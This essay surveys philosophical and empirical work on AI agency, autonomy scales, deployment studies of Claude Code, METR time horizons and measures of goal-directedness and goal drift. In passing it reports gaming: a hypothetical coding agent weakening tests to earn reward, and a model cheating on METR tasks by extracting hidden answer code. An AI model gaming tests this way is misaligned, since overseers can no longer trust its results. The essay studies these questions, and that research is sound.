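| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | All living things; a chess engine | At least minimal, since it keeps trying until the test passes |
| Autonomy | Starting by itself, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge | All animals; a game-playing learner | Low, since it waits for a request |
| Efficacy | Acting on the physical world without human help or monitoring | All animals; goal-directed robots | Low, since it changes files while a person supervises |
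| Planning | Coherent plans over long periods | Scrub jays; reinforcement learners | Some, within the task |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and reflecting on them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals | Disputed |

He puts goal-directedness first because he thinks a system without it isn't an agent at all. A robot that chose its movements at random could knock things over without help, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal. The other four dimensions can vary independently. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, is high on every dimension except efficacy. One system has more agency overall than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If a cat is more autonomous than a coding agent but the coding agent plans further ahead, neither has more agency overall.

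Dung uses the dimensions to ask which systems might gain power at people's expense. He assumes this danger depends on agency, and says the assumption is controversial. Taking power from humanity would probably require long-term plans as well as goals, and low autonomy and efficacy would make it harder. He finds intentionality the hardest dimension to connect with the danger. A system that revises its goals may be harder to predict, but some philosophers think reflection would make it less likely to seek power in dangerous ways.

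Limits on autonomy and efficacy look less reassuring as safeguards because a programmer can loosen them without altering the model. For example, the programmer can schedule hourly prompts for the coding agent and give it permission to change a live website. But a model that plans badly will still plan badly with more permissions.

He also applies the dimensions to moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A minority of philosophers think that some kind of agency would be enough without consciousness, and Dung asks what kind that could be, without committing himself to their view. A system without preferences has no interests that come from agency, but the fact that a chess engine "wants" the queen doesn't mean that losing it matters to the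 engine. Long-term plans might help explain why killing a being would be wrong, since death would frustrate them. Intentionality seems to him the most promising dimension, because a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them has begun to care about them. On this reasoning, a programmer who shuts down the coding agent halfway through the repair stops it from reaching its goal but wrongs nobody, unless the agent is capable of the kind of reflection Korsgaard had in mind.

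### Whose goals are they?

Popa gives the sceptics their clearest argument about goals. She imagines software that monitors a patient's mental health and, when the information is ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm. It reaches each judgment by itself, and its designers didn't list every possible case in advance. But overestimating the risk makes sense only because people want patients to seek help, and that goal came from the designers. Any goals the software sets itself are steps towards that goal. An animal's goals of surviving and reproducing don't come from a research programme. When the software fails, she says, we should hold the designers and programmers responsible, and possibly the medical professionals who thought it suitable for the patient.

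She is objecting to the idea that an AI system could be morally responsible, and doesn't deny that it can be an agent in some sense. Engineers often call a system autonomous when it runs without human intervention, or when it finds its own way to a goal in a changing environment. Neither kind of autonomy makes the system morally responsible for what it does. One of the philosophers surveyed in *(No) Separation of Concerns* similarly distinguishes technical from decisional autonomy, because a system can run entirely by itself and still only give advice.

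But people also work towards goals that others set. An accountant who prepares a tax return acts for reasons, even though the work began with the client's wish to pay less tax. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people mostly set the goals of today's AI systems, but they deny that having goals set by others is part of the general idea of agency, because natural agents form and change their final goals. They think that a sponge larva looking for a place on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner mapping a room both have some claim to be agents.

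But the accountant can refuse, and perhaps the vacuum cleaner can't. This moves the dispute from a goal's origin to whether the system could reject it, which is much easier to investigate. It also makes Popa's view similar to Korsgaard's.

Her argument is also weak because training may teach a system to do something its designers never wanted, even though they wrote the reward. If a coding agent learned to weaken tests because that earned a reward, "the designers' goal" would be a poor description of what it was steering towards. The designers could still be responsible for what it did, as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites someone. Cats and toddlers act even though we don't hold them morally responsible, so someone who doubts that an AI system can be responsible need not deny that it has any agency.

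Gardner and Baulin object more broadly. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably means only living things, and use "agentic" for programs that give an impression of agency. They call much of what is called agentic AI "a sophisticated facade". They say that words like "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical precision to a description of the network's calculations. This is true, but a complete description of nerve cells wouldn't mention beliefs either, and people have beliefs. The argument therefore needs their further claim that self-maintenance is what matters for agency. Bacteria maintain themselves, so someone who thinks bacteria have little agency will not accept that claim.

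Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue instead from how language-model agents behave. They say that these systems inherit language models' unpredictability and tendency to make things up, and so are not "normal agents" that can sustain coherent goals in different settings. If the coding agent rewrites the test instead of the code just because the programmer worded the request differently, it is harder to say that the agent had the goal of repairing the code. Developers may be able to reduce this inconsistency, since the objection doesn't depend on what the systems are made of.

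### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

If two people know everything about what a system does and how it works inside, but still disagree about whether it is an agent, their disagreement is probably about the word or about something they value. The dispute over whether a thermostat is an agent is about the word, and so is much of the dispute over R-Max, which both sides understand completely. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier argues for a narrower sense of "agent", as something that things can be "up to". She is recommending a use of the word, and we can judge it by whether it is helpful.

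Not everyone thinks we are free to choose a definition of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, treats agency as a genuine kind whose essential property is the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. If agency is a genuine kind, a definition of it can be wrong, much as it would be wrong to define gold by its colour, and philosophers who argue about definitions may be trying to discover what agency is. By the article's definition, the coding agent is an agent if it compares what different edits would do before making one.

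Whether it does so is a question of fact. So is whether the clash of time zones caused its edit, and whether its explanation comes from the process that made the edit. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, want agency to be open to this kind of inspection. They look for action that is grounded in beliefs and desires, coherent with a model of the world, and causally traceable. Their criteria may not persuade someone who thinks only living things can be agents, but they give researchers something to look for inside a system.

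Responsibility is a separate question, because two people could agree on all the facts and on how to use "agent" and still disagree about who should pay when a coding agent deletes a customer's records. Denying that the system is an agent doesn't reduce the damage either. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are autonomous agents, criticise those who think that most of the risk would disappear if people stopped believing the hype.

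## What does it mean for an AI system to be autonomous?

Ancient Greek writers called a city autonomous when it lived under its own laws. Immanuel Kant applied the idea to persons in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where a person is autonomous when she acts on a law that her own reason gives her, and not merely from fear, appetite or someone else's command. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only because he fears losing customers is not autonomous in this sense, even if he has worked alone for thirty years. A trainee pharmacist whose supervisor checks every prescription may be autonomous, since she can hold herself to the same standard he holds her to.

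People who call software autonomous usually mean something less demanding. In robotics, according to Feng and colleagues, the word broadly means able to operate for a long time without a human operator. The working definition of autonomy is similar, and it leaves open whether the system has principles and where they come from.

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" much as Dung does. In their textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns which rooms get dirty on which days is more autonomous in this sense than one that follows a fixed route, though both may work unsupervised. Other people mean that a system chooses its own goals, which is probably why the autonomous machines in films are frightening. Lawyers also use the word in their own ways, particularly for weapons.

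Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines autonomy by who has authority over the agent. He calls an agent "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorization that sets what the agent may do on that person's behalf and that the person can revoke. If nobody holds a mandate, the agent is autonomous, even if an owner can shut it down and its goals came from someone else.

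A program that has learned chess by playing millions of games against itself has a great deal of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, because its designers gave it the rules and it worked out the strategy. Nobody supervises its games. Ferreira also counts such self-play programs as autonomous. But the program didn't choose to pursue checkmate and can't take up another goal, and Kant would have said it has no will.

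A coding agent that works through the night with approval switched off is just as unsupervised, but Ferreira counts it as delegated because the programmer can withdraw her permission in the morning. His distinction is more useful for deciding who must answer for the agent's work than for predicting what the agent will do, since two copies of the same program could behave identically even if someone held a mandate over only one of them.

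### Scales of autonomy

Most scales of autonomy descend from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978, while studying how people control undersea vehicles remotely. It has ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer selects an action and informs the person in time for them to stop it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person about it.

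The scale measures both who decides what to do and whether the human is told about it. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in whether it always reports afterwards, reports when asked, or reports when it decides to. A coding agent that needs the programmer's approval before acting is at about level 5. If it doesn't need approval, its level depends partly on whether it reports to the programmer.

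The best-known successor is a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering association. It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its conditions, such as one city in good weather, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. So a level 4 taxi in its own city may need no more supervision than a level 5 car, though it can drive in fewer places.

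SAE advises against calling any of these cars autonomous. It objects that people now use the word as a synonym for "automated", which hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data sent from elsewhere. It also notes that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced automated car obeys its user's commands. This legal sense is the same as Kant's, or close to it, and SAE is right that no car is autonomous in this sense.

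Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They keep everything else fixed by imagining the same agent at each level, with the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the research | Directs everything |
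| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads reports while she analyses data | Takes over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses it, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report by itself | Reads the logs or uses an emergency off-switch |

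Because the same agent could work at any of these levels, they conclude that autonomy is a design decision. They distinguish autonomy from agency, for example by contrasting the calculator agent with the better-equipped one that stops for feedback.

The claim is right about turning autonomy down, since a developer can make any agent wait. Turning it up is only partly a matter of design, because a poor agent allowed to run alone will still fail at hard tasks. This is a problem for the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. A reckless agent that never asks for anything and usually fails would therefore get a low level,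 even though it would keep running without supervision. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but someone deciding whether to leave it running also wants to know how much help it will wait for.

Level 4 also covers very different degrees of supervision. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve whatever they are shown, at which point the agent is effectively at level 5.

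*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed, since a new tool that can alter a database, for instance, creates new occasions for the agent to ask permission. The certificate would describe an agent in a particular setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, the product's design and how the user supervises it.

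### How long and how freely deployed agents work

Anthropic could study this at scale because it runs both Claude and Claude Code. For Claude Code, its researchers measured how long the agent worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. They looked only at interactive sessions, in which a person takes part.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from the middle of that month. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

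Turn duration is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic admits, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. A turn can also run long because the model is stuck. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

The researchers also counted how often people let Claude Code act without approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may just have found the setting. The difference may also partly reflect who kept using the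 product, since people who disliked it were less likely to reach 750 sessions. And in the 91% of turns without an interruption, we can't tell whether the user was watching.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking lowers its autonomy in the working sense, regardless of who decided that it should ask.

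The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on Claude, and used Claude to rate each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The two ratings did not always rise together, although some researchers argue that risk increases with autonomy. Routine checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, but the true share is probably lower, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

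A session's length and approval settings do not show who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

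So in a typical session, the agent has considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal but little in choosing the goal. Both studies leave out sessions in which no person interacts with the agent. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably the most autonomous. The studies also cover only the products of one company, which has an interest in showing that people trust them.

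### Why METR's time horizon is not a measure of autonomy

One of the most widely cited figures about AI agents is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon of five hours does not mean the model can work alone for five hours.

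METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating success to length. If *p* is the probability of success, *t* the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

where *k* says how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The agent's odds are then two to one on a one-hour task, or 67%, and one to two on a four-hour task, or 33%. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, which is always the shorter of the two.

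This calculation doesn't include how long the agent runs or how much anyone supervises it. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, and every model works without help or supervision during a test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached nearly five hours. The two models were equally autonomous while METR tested them, but Opus 4.5 could do harder work.

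Anthropic compared METR's five-hour figure with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns in Claude Code. It warned that the two are not directly comparable, but still concluded that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, but the two numbers hardly support it. The five hours are how long a person would need for the task, and an agent working about seven times as fast would finish it in one 42-minute turn.

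An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such an agent a two-hour task may have picked one it will never complete.

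The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, a person would need about a work week for the longest tasks that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had estimated a doubling time of seven months. METR's earlier set of tasks could not measure week-long work directly. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update adds much longer tasks.

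It also adds tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

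METR has acknowledged that its time horizons are imprecise. In January a researcher behind the measure listed its limitations for METR (2026), including a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 that ran from one hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The researcher also noted that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that some jobs are not worth giving to a machine that succeeds less than 98% of the time. In March METR (2026) estimated that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

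The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

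Figures from inside the companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. But Naam notes that an expert may do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the outsiders who set its official length. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, and some of it must come from the messiness of real work.

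OpenAI's figures also vary widely by kind of work. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve finished models. A researcher deciding what to leave to an agent overnight would learn more from these percentages than from any single time horizon.

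## How can goal-directedness be defined and measured?

As the backup script illustrates, measuring a system's autonomy does not show how goal-directed it is. The working definition of goal-directedness depends on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. This definition draws on Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do.

From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how we know that an alarm clock set for seven will ring then. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that it has beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what is reasonable given them. Someone playing against a chess engine can't calculate the currents in its processor and has probably never read its code. But if she leaves her queen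 undefended, she can predict that the engine will take it, because she assumes that it is trying to win.

This works partly because she already knows what counts as winning at chess. With a language-model agent, we may have to guess the goal before we can test whether assuming it helps.

### The objection that everything has a goal

We can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock, which we could say has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Likewise, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

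Mathematical definitions of goals have the same problem. Researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. A function that scores every outcome zero makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, points out that expected utility can also trivially describe any behaviour if the function scores whole histories of actions. For the rock, such a function would give 1 to the exact path it took and 0 to every other path.

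Dennett replies that ascribing a goal has to be useful. Gravity predicts the rock's behaviour better than its supposed goal does. Other researchers add a preference for simple goals. A utility function that rewards a single exact history takes about as long to write down as the history itself, so it records the behaviour without explaining it. We can also refuse to count a system's own actions as outcomes, which rules out the goal of doing exactly what it did.

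These replies rule out rocks, but a working thermostat is harder to exclude. "It keeps the room at 19 degrees" is a short and useful prediction about something outside the thermostat. It may be best to accept that a thermostat is slightly goal-directed, since the definition allows for degrees.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agents, which it defines as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very well, but it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit probably would adapt if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

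Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter then makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, and lets it learn this over many trials. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left, but a mouse with a fixed habit of running right will not.

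The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, it would still switch the machine on when the room was too cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. For most reinforcement learners, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but generally not the finished system, which no longer learns.

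The result for a chess engine depends on how it works. If we changed the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a trained network that picks each move without looking ahead would keep checkmating its opponents, and losing, until someone retrained it. An engine that reads the rules from a file and searches through possible moves could adapt as soon as we edited the file, at least as far ahead as it could search. If the rules were part of its code, we could reasonably say that changing them had created a new engine.

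A coding agent's model doesn't learn between tasks either, but the text it processes during a task can include information about changes in the world. If the programmer writes that the "delete" command now only archives files, the agent may start using the command more freely. So a language-model agent wouldn't necessarily fail the test just because its weights are frozen.

The test requires the researcher to decide which parts of a situation are mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which are ordinary events, such as the mouse's position. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the same situation can contain an agent or not, depending on how the researcher labels its parts. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness in degrees.

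### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a candidate utility function U and a system with policy π, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each option in each situation, it is

MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

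D is one of the system's decisions, and n is the number of options it has in that decision. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Each π* is the policy of an imaginary system that pursues U with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is named after entropy, a measure of randomness. Including different levels of success allows a clumsy system to still count as goal-directed.

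Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and then goes left or right. Its utility U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. In the model, the mouse chooses each direction with probability proportional to e^(βU). If β is 0, it is equally likely to go either way. As β rises, it goes to the cheese more reliably, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese.

If the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability *p*, the imaginary mouse that best predicts it does too. The formula then becomes

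MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For a mouse that gets the cheese 90% of the time, this is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |
| Never | Minus infinity | 1 |

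MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese and 0.19 for one that gets it 80% of the time. Dividing by 0.693 converts these to 1 bit and about 0.28 bits.

A mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because avoiding it so reliably is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. A mouse always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, such as sunny weather. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, so ten independent choices like this one could give up to 10 bits. A higher total may therefore only reflect a longer task.

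The researchers tried the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal without going over a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 in natural units when the goal was one square wide, but only 16.8 when it was three squares wide. More policies do well on the easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal. But the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and the utility function that best fitted its behaviour gave a score of about 34 even with the wider goal. A low score for the official goal may therefore mean that a system is pursuing a narrower one.

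A high MEG score can also be misleading. If a bell always hangs beside the cheese, a mouse heading for the cheese looks just as directed at the bell. Researchers would have to move the bell to tell which goal the mouse is pursuing, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones. MEG can be used only if researchers can run other policies in the same environment, and it may require too much computation for large problems. Researchers could not apply it directly to a coding agent working in a company's live systems.

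### Do language models use the abilities they have?

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not have used it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

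A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it needed several to be confident. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block, and used this to calculate how high its tower should have been. Suppose a random pair averages 15 centimetres, the model should be able to reach 18 given how well it measures, and it builds 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

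In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, and sometimes also build them. To make building harder, the researchers replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones, and 20% of the time they added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to the reply it received.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when the task involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as specified, but no better than the others when they also had to plan them, so their scores were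 lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The calculation assumes that a short test shows a model's full ability. If a model underuses its ability in the short test too, its score for the larger task will be too high. The eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current products, although the method could still work for those products.

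In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through fully visible grids toward a goal square. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

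The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A score that compared its behaviour only with the goal of reaching the square would show some inefficiency but not the attraction to keys.

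They also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves mostly fitted this map. A wrong move may therefore come from a wrong map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But a probe can find only what its designers look for, and finding information inside a model doesn't by itself prove that the model uses it.

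### Goal drift over long tasks

An agent may pursue its goal well at first and then gradually stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, set its goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score compares the agent with one under no such pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

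The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A stronger prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents did worse when they had to change goals. In another version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents were also worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

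When the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift scores were much lower, so the length of the text alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They cautiously conclude that the agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour.

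*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Others identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. In a version where the goal changed partway, models bought the right shares with new money but kept the wrong ones they already held, although the prompt required them to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently. Developers who pass a long task from a cheaper model to a stronger one may therefore pass on the cheaper model's mistakes.

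The size of the inherited drift depended heavily on the setting, and Menon and colleagues got different results when they tried an emergency room, where agents had to rank patients. They also warn that an agent that never drifts may be harder to correct if its goal is bad.

### Who decides what the goal is?

All these measures require someone to propose a goal, or at least a set of things the system might be trying to affect. Everitt and colleagues could propose one easily because they had written it in the prompt. Proposing one would be harder with a recommendation system that might be influencing its users' tastes in ways nobody has thought to measure. A low MEG score would then not show that the system has no goal.

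Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency always depends on the observer's "reference frame". An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and how much change counts as adapting. If an observer of the coding agent draws the boundary around the language model, the system returns text. If the boundary also includes the harness, the system edits files until the test passes. Including the programmer adds a person who wanted the test to pass.

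Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internals. This seems too strong if it means that the measurements are just opinions. A train passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, since she is still relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, but anyone who states the frame can measure her speed and can get it wrong. Some frames are also more useful than others for a given question. For example, someone who wants to know which files will change overnight is better off treating the model and its harness as one system.

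### Coherence arguments

Some writers on AI safety have argued that we can expect advanced systems to be goal-directed, whatever measurements show today. Their argument starts from a money pump. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers. If she starts with juice, she pays for coffee, then tea, then juice again, and ends up with the same drink and three pence less. They argue that a capable system would avoid such losses, so its preferences would become coherent. It would then behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, and so would steer the world toward outcomes that rank highly under that function.

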